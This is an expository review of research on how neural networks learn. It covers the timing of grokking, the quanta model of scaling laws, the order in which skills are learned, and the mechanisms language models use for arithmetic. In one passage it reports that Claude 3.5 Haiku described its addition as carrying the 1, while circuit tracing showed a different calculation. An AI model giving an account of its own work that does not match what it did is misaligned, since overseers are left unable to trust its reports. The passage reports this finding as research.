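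They first measured how much such a network can memorize. They trained small networks on random answers and counted how many bits of information each could store. Capacity grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter. For p = 113, this gives the size at which a network could just memorize the training set:

- Division by zero is impossible, so there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 pairs, and half of them is 6,328.
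- The network chooses each answer from 115 symbols (113 numbers and two signs), so a random answer carries log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits. The whole set carries about 43,300 bits.
- At 0.785 bits per parameter, storing them takes about 55,000 parameters, or a width of about 38.

Grokking does not begin at this size. Networks slightly smaller than this already generalized almost perfectly, so they had found something more compact than a table of answers. Networks somewhat larger had room to memorize everything and still generalized without delay. The sizes at which all ten runs fit the training pairs before generalizing were larger still.

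Song and Ye explain this as a race between two processes. The memorization time is the number of epochs that a network needs to fit random answers containing the same amount of information as the task. The generalization time is the number it needs to reach 99 percent accuracy on unseen division problems. They found that memorization time depended mainly on the fraction f of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

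memorization time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f) epochs.

This gives a memorization time of about 3,100 epochs when the data fill half the capacity and about 21 epochs when they fill a twentieth. For p = 113, those fractions correspond to about 110,000 and 1.1 million parameters, so a tenfold increase in size makes memorization roughly 150 times faster. According to Song and Ye's fitted law, the same increase makes generalization only about 13 times faster.

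A few additional runs at p = 113 show where the memorization formula works.

| Width | Parameters | Capacity filled | Epochs from the formula | Epochs measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | 1,544,000 | 3.6% | 18 | 17 (average of two runs) |
| 64 | 146,000 | 37.8% | 800 | 814 (average of two runs) |
| 56 | 114,000 | 48.6% | 2,700 | 10,416 and 11,724 |

The formula's estimates are far too low near half capacity. Song and Ye stopped their main runs at 5,000 epochs and left unfinished runs out of the averages, so the averages near half capacity include only the faster runs. Larger networks therefore have an even greater advantage at memorizing than the formula suggests.

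Across the ten primes, the size at which grokking began closely tracked the size at which the two measured times cross, with a rank correlation of 0.988. But grokking typically began at a size about a third below the crossing point, and the gap changed with the training settings. The two quantities are also not independent, because Song and Ye calculated both the generalization time and the delay from the same record of test accuracy.

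Many of the delays are much shorter than the thousands of epochs in the classic examples. At p = 113 and width 64, the shortest delay among ten runs was three epochs. A network of that size needs about 800 epochs to memorize random answers, while the fitted law predicts that it generalizes in under 200. A three-epoch delay probably doesn't mean that the network memorized the whole training set and then replaced the memorized answers.

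### A limit on grokking, and what size changes

Song and Ye used their results to predict when grokking would disappear. They fitted two laws to the ten primes,

generalization time = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11),

memorization time = 2.94 × e^(15.5f),

where P is the number of parameters. The second is a separate fit from the memorization formula above, restricted to networks whose data fill at least 22 percent of capacity. In a small network, f is large and memorization is too slow to win. In an extremely large one, memorization still takes about three epochs, while the generalization time keeps falling. Memorization wins only over a range of sizes in between. A larger prime gives a larger training set, which narrows this range, and the two laws stop crossing at p ≈ 168. Above that prime, they predict that no network of any size would grok consistently.

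The results for larger primes only partly support this. Song and Ye tested 18 widths for 197, from about 110,000 to 10 million parameters, and 19 widths for 199. None of these widths produced a delay in all ten runs, but individual runs still showed one, and eight of ten did at an additional width for 197. All ten runs showed grokking at three widths for 173 and at one width each for 181 and 191. The statistical uncertainty in the critical prime spans 149 to 193, so these cases do not contradict the general trend.

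The evidence for the claim about networks of every size is weaker. The laws stop crossing where the data fill about 7 percent of capacity, well outside the range Song and Ye used to fit them. For the width-216 network in the table, the second memorization law predicts about 5 epochs, but the measured time was 17. In a separate set of runs at 197, the measured times did cross, at about 12 million parameters.

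Song and Ye ran a more convincing test by reducing the data. At 197, training on 40 percent of the pairs instead of half brought grokking back in all five runs at about 760,000 parameters. With 25 percent, grokking returned at only about 107,000 parameters. Less data makes memorization easier, so a smaller network can memorize before it generalizes.

These results complicate Furman's suggestion that a larger network makes a simple program easier to find. Song and Ye's larger networks did generalize in fewer epochs, but over much of the range spare capacity sped up memorization even more, so size alone did not favor the general circuit. Most of the larger networks still generalized in the end. Size mainly changed whether they first fitted the training pairs without a general circuit, and so whether that circuit had anything to replace.

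### When most examples appear only once

The networks in these experiments train on the same few thousand examples hundreds or millions of times, whereas large language models train on most of their text once or a few times. Kumar and colleagues point out that grokking is impossible with an unlimited supply of new data. Each new example is in effect a test example, so the training loss matches the test loss throughout, and the network cannot go through a long period of doing well in training and badly on unseen data.

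A stored answer also cannot lower the loss on later examples if its question never comes up again, whereas a general rule can. Song and Ye's figure of 21 epochs means that the model saw every example 21 times, but a model on its first pass has seen most of its data only once. We therefore cannot use their crossing point to predict the size at which a language model will start to memorize. The critical dataset size does not apply directly either, because Varma and colleagues define it for a fixed set that the network can fit completely. Training text does contain repeated passages, and memorizing those can still lower the loss.

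Language is also a mixture of many tasks. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to remain useful ideas there, but their explanation of grokking depends on memorization being clearly faster to learn than generalization and needing clearly larger weights for the same output. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably vary widely in how fast they are learned and how large their weights must be. Even if general circuits replace narrower ones in such a model, they could do so at different times, without a sudden jump in its overall performance.

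## The quanta model: skills accumulate in order of frequency

A language model has to learn many tasks, yet its average error on text falls smoothly as the model grows. Each doubling in size tends to cut the error by about the same percentage. This is an example of a scaling law, a regular relation between a network's average error and its size, data or training compute. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that the smooth curve is an average over many small, sudden improvements. In their theory, a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, and larger networks accumulate more of them. The theory also predicts how fast the error should fall.

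### From skill frequencies to a scaling law

Michaud and colleagues start from three hypotheses.

1. Many prediction problems, such as predicting text, break down into a list of skills and pieces of knowledge. At any moment a network either has or has not learned each one.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness. Scaling up adds quanta from further down the list.
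3. The frequencies at which predictions rely on the quanta follow a power law.

If p_k is the share of examples on which the k-th quantum helps, the power law is

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive number and ∝ means "is proportional to". Michaud and colleagues assume for simplicity that each example depends on just one quantum. The loss on that example is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards. Since the frequencies add up to 1, a network that has learned the first n quanta has an average loss of

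L_n = a(p₁ + … + p_n) + b(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) = a + (b − a)(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …).

The loss can't fall below a, so the excess loss is L_n − a. It is proportional to the combined frequency of all the quanta that the network still lacks. Replacing that sum with an integral gives

L_n − a ∝ ∫ k^−(α+1) dk (from n to infinity) = n^−α / α.

The excess loss is therefore proportional to n^−α, and halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many quanta.

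To derive how excess loss depends on network size, Michaud and colleagues assume every quantum uses the same number of parameters. Then n grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, and the excess loss is proportional to N^−α. For data, they assume a network learns a quantum once the training set contains some fixed number of examples that use it. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of the k-th quantum, so the number of quanta that reach the threshold is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). The excess loss is then proportional to D^−(α/(α+1)). Halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α + 1) times as much data, which is double the factor for parameters.

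The table compares two values of α. Michaud and colleagues measured the lower one on language models and chose the higher one for an artificial task.

| | α = 0.083 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the 10th quantum relative to the 1st | 1/12 | 1/25 |
| Share of examples covered by the first 1,000 quanta | 46% | 95% |
| Increase in quanta, or parameters, that halves the excess loss | about 4,200 times | 5.7 times |
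| Increase in data that halves the excess loss | about 8,500 times | 11 times |

When α is 0.083, rare quanta matter so much that a network with the thousand most common quanta would still lack the right one for more than half of all examples. The factor of 4,200 is probably too high, however. The exponent 0.083 describes the language models' whole loss, and some of that loss is irreducible because nobody can predict every next word, so the excess loss must fall faster than the whole loss.

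### Five hundred small tasks

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial problem built to satisfy its assumptions. Each input has 600 binary digits. The first 500 identify one of 500 tasks, and the other 100 are random. Each task has a fixed set of three positions among the random digits, and the network has to compute whether those positions hold an odd or even number of 1s. If a task uses positions 4, 19 and 80, and these hold 1, 0 and 1, the answer is "even". The network is trained only on inputs and answers, so it must learn the three positions for every task.

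The task frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common task made up about 35 percent of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. On each task, the loss stayed flat and then dropped abruptly once the network had enough neurons, data or training time. The drops came roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a smooth power law.

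So the mechanism can produce a scaling law, at least when the experimenters supply the separate tasks and the power law. Even then, some of the predicted exponents were wrong. Over training steps, Michaud and colleagues expected an exponent of 0.29 but measured about 0.45, because the networks learned rare tasks sooner than expected. They had assumed that a task a hundred times rarer would take a hundred times as long to learn, but the measured relation implies that it takes only about 42 times as long. The exponent for parameters was slightly too low when α was small and too high when α was large. They suggest that a network's size affects both how well it trains and how much it can hold.

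### Single tokens and clusters of gradients

For real language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same collection of text. They recorded the loss of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on about 10 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model predicts). Across the six smaller models, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did worse than this trend, and they left it out of the fit. With α = 0.083, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.077 over training steps, but they measured values between 0.037 and 0.06. Small models running out of capacity before training ends could explain some of the gap.

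On some tokens, the loss drops at one model size and stays flat otherwise, as it would if predicting the token depended on one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes, and they call these polygenic. For example, predicting a word in a conversation between two physicists might depend on grammar, the topic and a fact about physics, which models could learn at different sizes.

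Polygenic tokens make the theory hard to test, because a gradual curve could be either the sum of many small steps or the result of a smooth process. Abrupt curves are also ambiguous, because there was only one model of each size and a sudden drop on one token might be an accident of a particular training run. Michaud and colleagues say that repeated runs with different random starting points would help distinguish these possibilities. They consider their riskiest assumption to be, probably, that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

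Michaud and colleagues also tried to find individual quanta inside a model. The gradient of the loss on a token measures how sensitive that loss is to each weight, so if a model uses the same components to predict two tokens, their gradients should be similar. They computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, then grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many of the groups made sense. In most groups the model predicted the same token each time, usually for the same reason, but one group contained different numbers that each continued a sequence.

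If the groups correspond to quanta, their sizes should also follow the power law, with a slope of −1.08 on a log-log plot of size against rank. Michaud and colleagues measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and found the rough agreement encouraging.

This is weak support, though. The same method gave a slope of about −1.1 for a network trained on the 500 parity tasks, where the true slope is −1.4. That error is almost twice the gap between the predicted and measured slopes for the language model. Small differences in slope also have large consequences. With a slope of −1.08, halving the excess loss takes thousands of times as many quanta, whereas with −1.24 it takes about 18 times as many.

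### Scaling laws without discrete skills

The derivation of the scaling law adds up the error from components that a network has yet to learn, and it does not require the network to learn each one suddenly. If a network learned every component gradually but finished the common ones long before the rare ones, the remaining error would still follow roughly the same power law. Michaud and colleagues point out that an earlier theory by Blake Bordelon and colleagues has a similar form. That theory sums the error over eigenmodes, which are mathematical components of the function to be learned, while the quanta model sums it over skills.

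Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan explained scaling laws by relating the exponent to the data's dimension d, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Their theory doesn't require a list of components. One can picture the network as approximating a smooth surface with small patches. Making the patches half as wide takes 2^d times as many, so the error falls as a power of the number of patches, and it falls slowly when d is large.

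The quanta model predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1), which is lower than the parameter exponent, while some other theories predict that the two are equal. Michaud and colleagues compared published exponents from many studies and found them too messy to show which prediction is right. Their model also treats parameters and data as separate limits on the number of quanta, although in practice a larger network learns more from the same data.

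Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) extend the quanta model in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, and they accept that a scaling curve alone cannot confirm their mechanism. The curve also can't distinguish consolidation from accumulation. A network that keeps adding heuristics could produce the same power law as one that keeps replacing its rules with better ones, as long as the remaining error shrinks at the right rate.

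### A quantum can be a general algorithm

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum broadly, as a basic skill such as retrieving a fact or implementing an algorithm. One example is the text "2534 + 7261 =", which a model can continue only by doing arithmetic, since memorizing sums of large numbers would be very inefficient. Column addition could therefore be a single quantum, and so could recalling the name of a capital city. A network with a million quanta isn't necessarily a bag of heuristics, because the number of quanta doesn't indicate how many inputs each one serves.

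The quanta model conflicts with consolidation only in assuming that a network keeps every skill it learns. In effect, scaling can add quanta but not remove them. The model therefore doesn't allow column addition to replace ten narrower rules, since the network would then lose ten quanta and gain one.

Observing such a replacement between two checkpoints of one network would contradict the assumption. A token whose loss rises as models grow would also be some evidence against the theory, but a network could replace a rule without the loss rising on any token.

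The modular-addition network comes close to being a counterexample but is not one. Nanda and colleagues showed that the Fourier circuit took over the pairs that the network had memorized, but the quanta model describes the loss on unseen examples. The memorized answers never reduced that loss, so they would not count as quanta. A proper counterexample would be a network that stops using a rule that already works on unseen inputs, such as the last-digit rule.

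Networks can also lose skills without consolidating them into a general procedure. In some of their longer runs on parity tasks, Minniti and colleagues saw networks temporarily forget tasks, then recover to about the same number as before. They suspect instability in the training method. This forgetting breaks the rule that learned skills stay learned, but it does not support consolidation, because no general procedure had replaced the lost skills.

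Michaud and colleagues recognize that scaling might completely change what networks learn instead of adding to it. They leave the question to studies of networks' internals. They can't answer it with their own clusters, because these come from a single checkpoint of one small model.

### Competition for training updates

The quanta model also assumes that skills are independent and that frequency alone determines the order in which a network learns them. Michaud and colleagues suspected that a hierarchy of dependent skills might be more realistic. In later experiments, one skill sometimes affected another even when neither was part of the other.

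Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one of them ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, whereas it would have taken ten times as long if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after finishing the common one, a pattern they call the Domino effect.

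They attribute it largely to the training method. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the weight's effect on the loss, while SignGD moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Under SignGD, the common task has the larger gradient at first and determines the direction for almost every weight. Once the network has learned it, that task's gradient shrinks to almost nothing and the rare task determines the directions. In simulations, the rare task's learning time grew in proportion to its rarity under plain gradient descent, but under SignGD the delay stayed constant however rare the task was. Adam, a widely used training method, fell in between. Michaud and colleagues used Adam for their 500 tasks, which may be why their networks learned the rare ones sooner than expected.

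*Physics of Skill Learning* describes the competition with a simple equation. If u_i is the fraction of skill i that the network has yet to learn, then

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀),

where η sets the speed of learning and N₀ stands for updates that noise wastes. Each skill progresses according to its share of the total. For two skills, this gives u₂ = u₁^(p₂/p₁). With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the network has learned about 23 percent of the rare skill by the time it has learned 90 percent of the common one. With frequencies of 0.99 and 0.01, it has learned only 2 percent. The simplest version, called the Domino model, assumes a strong hierarchy among tasks and has the network learn them strictly one at a time.

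Language models probably do not learn in such a strict sequence. When Liu and colleagues simulated many skills with power-law frequencies, the Domino effect appeared only for steep power laws and the first few skills, and the other learning curves were smoother. Michaud and colleagues inferred a steepness of 1.083 for Pythia, which is close to 1, the shallowest of the three values simulated.

The equation also assumes that a network never loses a skill, because u_i can only fall. A good fit to the order in which skills are learned is therefore not evidence that real networks retain them.

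### Skills built from other skills

Some skills are parts of others. Minniti and colleagues replace frequency with a ratio, in which the time to learn a new computation is

time ∝ conditional complexity / demand.

The demand for a computation is the share of examples that need it, including those where it is only one step towards the answer. Its conditional complexity is how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. For example, computing x⁸ may be hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that has learned squaring, because squaring three times gives the answer.

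This suggests that networks should learn general, reusable parts early, since many tasks need them. But networks can also learn a specific task before the more general one it builds on, if the specific task is common enough in the training data. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks in which the answer to the "child" task combined the answer to its "parent" with one more parity. When child questions were only 1.1 times as common as parent questions, the networks learned the parent first in all 96 cases. When child questions were five times as common, the networks learned the child first in 73 of the 96.

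The tasks were the same in both conditions, so the frequencies alone changed the order of learning. A network that is often trained on a composite question can apparently learn a direct shortcut without first mastering the general part. If it later dropped the shortcut and used the general part, that would be consolidation, but we cannot tell from the order of learning whether this happens.

Minniti and colleagues also looked for quanta in a three-layer transformer trained to write numbers in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. They searched for groups of predictions that training improved at the same times. Each prediction either belonged to a group or did not. These groups explained between 45 and 53 percent of the variation in the training signal, depending on the layer. A method with the same number of components but without this restriction explained 75 to 79 percent. Part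 of the difference comes from updates that improved some predictions and made others worse, which the restricted method could not represent. Describing training in terms of on-or-off skills therefore captured much of what happened but also missed a good deal.

Naming numbers also has a short general procedure, so it is a small test of whether training finds one. Minniti and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer on 300 numbers, and it named 85 percent of the test numbers correctly. Its accuracy was only 62 percent on numbers with zeros between other digits, such as 3,002, and 51 percent on those that end in a small remainder after the thousands, such as 42,017. They then trained the same kind of transformer to imitate the intermediate computations of a second network, which they had built around a program for the task. Accuracy rose to 95 percent overall and to about 90 percent on each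 of the two difficult kinds. The transformer could therefore implement a more general method than it learned without this guidance, although it had only 300 examples to learn from.

### The order of skills in language models

Larger language models show some of the same ordering. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, over up to a trillion tokens of pretraining. The study tested checkpoints on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". It counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

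The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis holds that models learn skills in a stable order, and learn the parts of a composite task before the task itself. With a threshold of 80 percent, the order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. Models learned copying first, and learned multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning late. The composite task emerged no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one of them in 19, and before both in three.

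Two models trained on different data, one with much more code, still had a correlation of 0.87. Frequency alone would explain this only if each of these skills happened to be about as common in one dataset as in the other, so the difficulty of the skills and their dependence on one another probably matter too.

However, the fixed threshold accounts for some of the ordering. Suppose a model performs each of two steps correctly 85 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. It gets both steps right 72 percent of the time, so the composite task is still below the 80 percent threshold when both parts have passed it, even if the model needed to learn nothing further to combine them. The agreement between models also dropped substantially when Emmy Liu and colleagues set the threshold relative to each model's best score on a task. They argue that the fixed threshold is better, because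 a weak model can reach a large fraction of its own best score while still unable to do the task.

They also measured the internal activity that each task produces. To predict the learning curve of a held-out composite task, they combined the curves of other tasks with similar activity. These predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose for every model. Composite tasks therefore share something that the curves of simple tasks don't capture, as one would expect if chaining steps were an additional skill. That skill might be one general procedure for combining any two steps, or a separate rule for each common combination.

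## Arithmetic in language models: many small rules or one procedure

Short sums are one of the few tasks for which researchers have traced a language model's answers to individual neurons. Nikankin and colleagues gave the first detailed account and concluded that a bag of heuristics produces the answers. Other researchers have since described the same calculation as a rotation, like the one in the modular-addition circuit, or as a separate calculation for each digit.

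Nikankin and colleagues studied four models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older, weaker Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training on arithmetic. The problems used the four basic operations on numbers from 0 to 300, and the model had to produce the answer as a single token, without writing out any steps.

### The rules behind "226 − 68 ="

In Llama3-8B, the circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 starts with neurons in the first layer that respond to properties of each number, such as being greater than 100 or ending in 8. A few attention heads then copy information about the two numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt. The neurons that produce the answer are in the second half of the network, from layer 16 onwards. For a given operation, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, are enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for one operation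 are unique to it.

Many of these neurons act as heuristics. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The prompt "226 − 68 =" activates it because the answer is 158. Other neurons respond to particular digits in the answer. The table shows how one range rule and two digit rules would pick out 158. The range rule describes the real neuron, while the digit rules are made-up examples of a type that Nikankin and colleagues found.

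| Rule | 158 | 168 | 153 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Last digit is 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **2** | **2** | **2** |

In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and they raise scores by different amounts. Neurons whose rules don't apply should stay inactive. For example, one neuron in layer 29 responds when the answer to a subtraction is a multiple of 8, so it should stay inactive when the answer is 158.

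Nikankin and colleagues call these direct heuristics because they raise the scores of possible answers. Indirect heuristics respond to a property of only one of the two numbers, such as whether the first number is even, as 226 is. They often pass information to later layers instead of raising the scores of answers.

Nikankin and colleagues listed the types of rules they had noticed: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal operands and, for division, small sets of unrelated answers. They then compared each neuron with each rule. For a rule covering 1,000 problems, they took the 1,000 problems to which the neuron responded most strongly and counted a match if the rule covered at least 60 percent of them. For direct heuristics, they also took into account how much the neuron raised the score of the right answer. By this standard, 91 percent of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation matched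 at least one rule. Most of these neurons therefore respond to recognizable patterns, but the rules do not fully describe them, since up to 40 percent of a neuron's strongest responses can fall outside its rule.

### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules with two ablation experiments. In the first, they switched off every neuron that matched a given rule. Accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on other problems. They attribute the limited drop to some neurons that don't respond to every problem their rule covers, and to several other rules that still support the right answer.

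In the second experiment, the researchers took a single problem, listed the rules that covered it, and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons that matched unrelated rules. The rules that cover a problem therefore predict which neurons the model needs to solve it.

Llama3-8B's arithmetic errors seem to come from weak or unreliable rules rather than from gaps in what the rules cover. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems it got wrong had more neurons with matching rules on average, but those neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly lower.

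### The same rules through training

These experiments show what a finished model does. To find out whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, Nikankin and colleagues studied Pythia-6.9B, which has public training checkpoints. They examined checkpoints every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final one at step 143,000.

Among the heuristic neurons in the final model, the share that already followed their final rule rose gradually over training. This measure probably understates the continuity of the rules, because a rule that moved from one neuron to another would count as new.

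They then measured how much of the heuristics' total effect at each checkpoint came from neurons that the final model also used. The average was 79 percent. The rest came from rules that later stopped mattering, so the model did not simply accumulate rules. But the rules that remained were of the same kind, and there was no sign that a general procedure had replaced the ones that disappeared.

Finally, Nikankin and colleagues repeated the second ablation experiment at every checkpoint. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero each time, so the model had no separate mechanism that could do the task alone at any of these checkpoints. They concluded that the bag of heuristics emerged steadily and did not replace another mechanism.

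This is the most direct evidence on consolidation in a language model's arithmetic, but it has serious limits. Step 23,000 is already 16 percent of the way through training, and the model could have memorized common sums or used another method before then. The study tracked only one model, which was poor at arithmetic. The finished Pythia-6.9B answered 30 percent of the additions and 4 percent of the subtractions correctly. Its 75 percent on division is less impressive because half of the division problems have the answer 0. A model that never learns to subtract may not have reached the point where a general procedure would appear.

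Both Llama models answered 97 percent of the additions correctly and still depended on heuristic neurons, which partly addresses this concern. Ablating these neurons had a stronger effect in Llama3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues interpret as evidence of a more developed bag of heuristics. However, they examined only the finished Llama models, so they could not see whether earlier mechanisms had been replaced during training.

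The ablations also can't show that the rules are independent of one another, because removing these neurons would equally disable a single procedure that used them.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose such a procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with several circles:

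helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

T is the period, the distance after which positions on a circle repeat, and C is a fitted matrix that maps these nine quantities into the model's much larger internal representation. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, as in the Clock method for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the positions are as follows, in fractions of a turn.

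| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum, ignoring full turns | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | It is odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | Its last two digits are 95 |

With perfect precision, the last circle and the line would be enough to identify the answer. The shorter periods help rule out near misses such as 94 and 96, as the extra frequencies did in the modular-addition network. The language models' periods fit decimal notation, unlike that network's frequencies, which were unrelated to how people write numbers.

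Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether GPT-J uses the helix. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activity on that number with the helix fitted to the right number, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The helix raised the score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own activity on the right number. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by up to 6.13, and a polynomial by up to 3.09. The helix therefore keeps most of the information that the model uses for addition.

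Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into scores for the possible answers. The model needed only about 1 percent of the neurons to answer 80 percent of the problems. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with combinations of waves at the helix's periods, the model kept roughly three quarters of the performance it had with the real inputs.

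The middle step is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines to build the new helix, but they could not isolate that computation. They also found that the sum's helix mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they accept that rotation may be only one of several methods. On other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5 or dividing by 5 and rounding down, the helix kept less of the relevant information than the statistical summary did. The evidence for the helix account is therefore much stronger for addition than for arithmetic in general.

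### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In an article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described the model in terms of features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to recognizable properties of the input or output, and traced which features influenced one another as the model added 36 and 59.

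The calculation followed two parallel paths. On one, features for numbers of about the right size led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Neither path gave the answer alone, but together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had carried the 1, as in column addition. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced how it had produced the 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before, so the explanation did not match the calculation. Language models can also carry out column addition in writing, which is a different process from producing the answer in one step.

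The last-digit feature works like one entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums. It responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, but the model uses it in varied situations. It was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement that started at minute 6 and was expected to last about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

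The feature can also contribute to an intermediate result. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 would normally promote the answer 9, but other features detect the remaining step, and the model answers 27. A rule that covers only one pair of digits can therefore be general in the sense that the model reuses it in many contexts. Counting the problems that a rule covers in one format would miss this reuse.

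### One calculation at several levels

These accounts may describe the same neurons at different levels of detail. Suppose a neuron's input follows the wave cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10), and the neuron is active only when the wave exceeds 0.9. The wave equals 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and less for other digits, so the neuron is active only for sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a last-digit heuristic. If the wave instead has a period of 100 and peaks at 85, the same threshold makes the neuron active for sums from 78 to 92, which looks like a rule for rough size. Both neurons take their input from the same helix, even though their rules appear unrelated.

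In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) describe an intermediate level, with a separate group of neurons for each digit of the answer. They studied models including Llama 3 8B, which receives "347" as a single token rather than as separate digits. In one example, they copied the activity of only the last-digit neurons from the model's run on 261 + 512 = 773 into its run on 347 + 231 = 578. The answer changed to 573, which combines the last digit of 773 with the first two digits of 578.

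Across 200 pairs of additions, copying the hundreds group raised the average probability of the expected mixed answer from 0.2 percent to 46 percent. The mixed answer became the model's top choice in 68.5 percent of cases for the hundreds digit, 51 percent for the last digit and 33 percent for the tens digit. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were roughly half as high. The groups are also large, together containing about 60 percent of the neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B.

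Baeumel and colleagues see this as evidence of structured computation that goes beyond heuristics. Working out each digit separately does resemble column addition, but the hard part of column addition is passing the carry from one column to the next. Their main experiments didn't test this, because they used only problems without carries, for which the digits are independent. They do report that Llama 3 8B uses the same mechanisms when there is a carry. Within each group, the model could also be using a memorized table of one-digit sums.

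Some of the rules don't fit the helix. A neuron that responds to multiples of 8 needs a period of 8, which is not one of the helix's four periods, and a rule for two equal numbers doesn't correspond to any single circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that language models use periodic features for addition, but see them as part of a larger mechanism. This reading seems reasonable, particularly for subtraction, multiplication and division, though for addition many of the rules could be parts of one procedure.

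### What would separate the accounts

Finding waves inside a model is not enough to tell whether it does arithmetic with many small rules or one procedure. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every language model they examined in *Convergent Evolution*. They found the same periods in older word-representation systems that cannot do arithmetic, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People write some numbers, such as multiples of 10, more often than others, so a model can pick up these periods without learning to calculate with them.

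Fu and colleagues compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, after training both on the same text. The LSTM's number representations had the stronger wave with period 10. They then trained a simple classifier to read a number's last digit from its representation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 85 with the transformer and about 0 with the LSTM. In the LSTM, the ten groups of numbers sharing a last digit had different averages, but the representations within each group varied so much that the groups overlapped.

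In another experiment, they replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. A transformer trained on this text still had the waves, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. This doesn't undermine Kantamneni and Tegmark's main evidence, because that came from changing the model's activity and measuring the effect on its answers.

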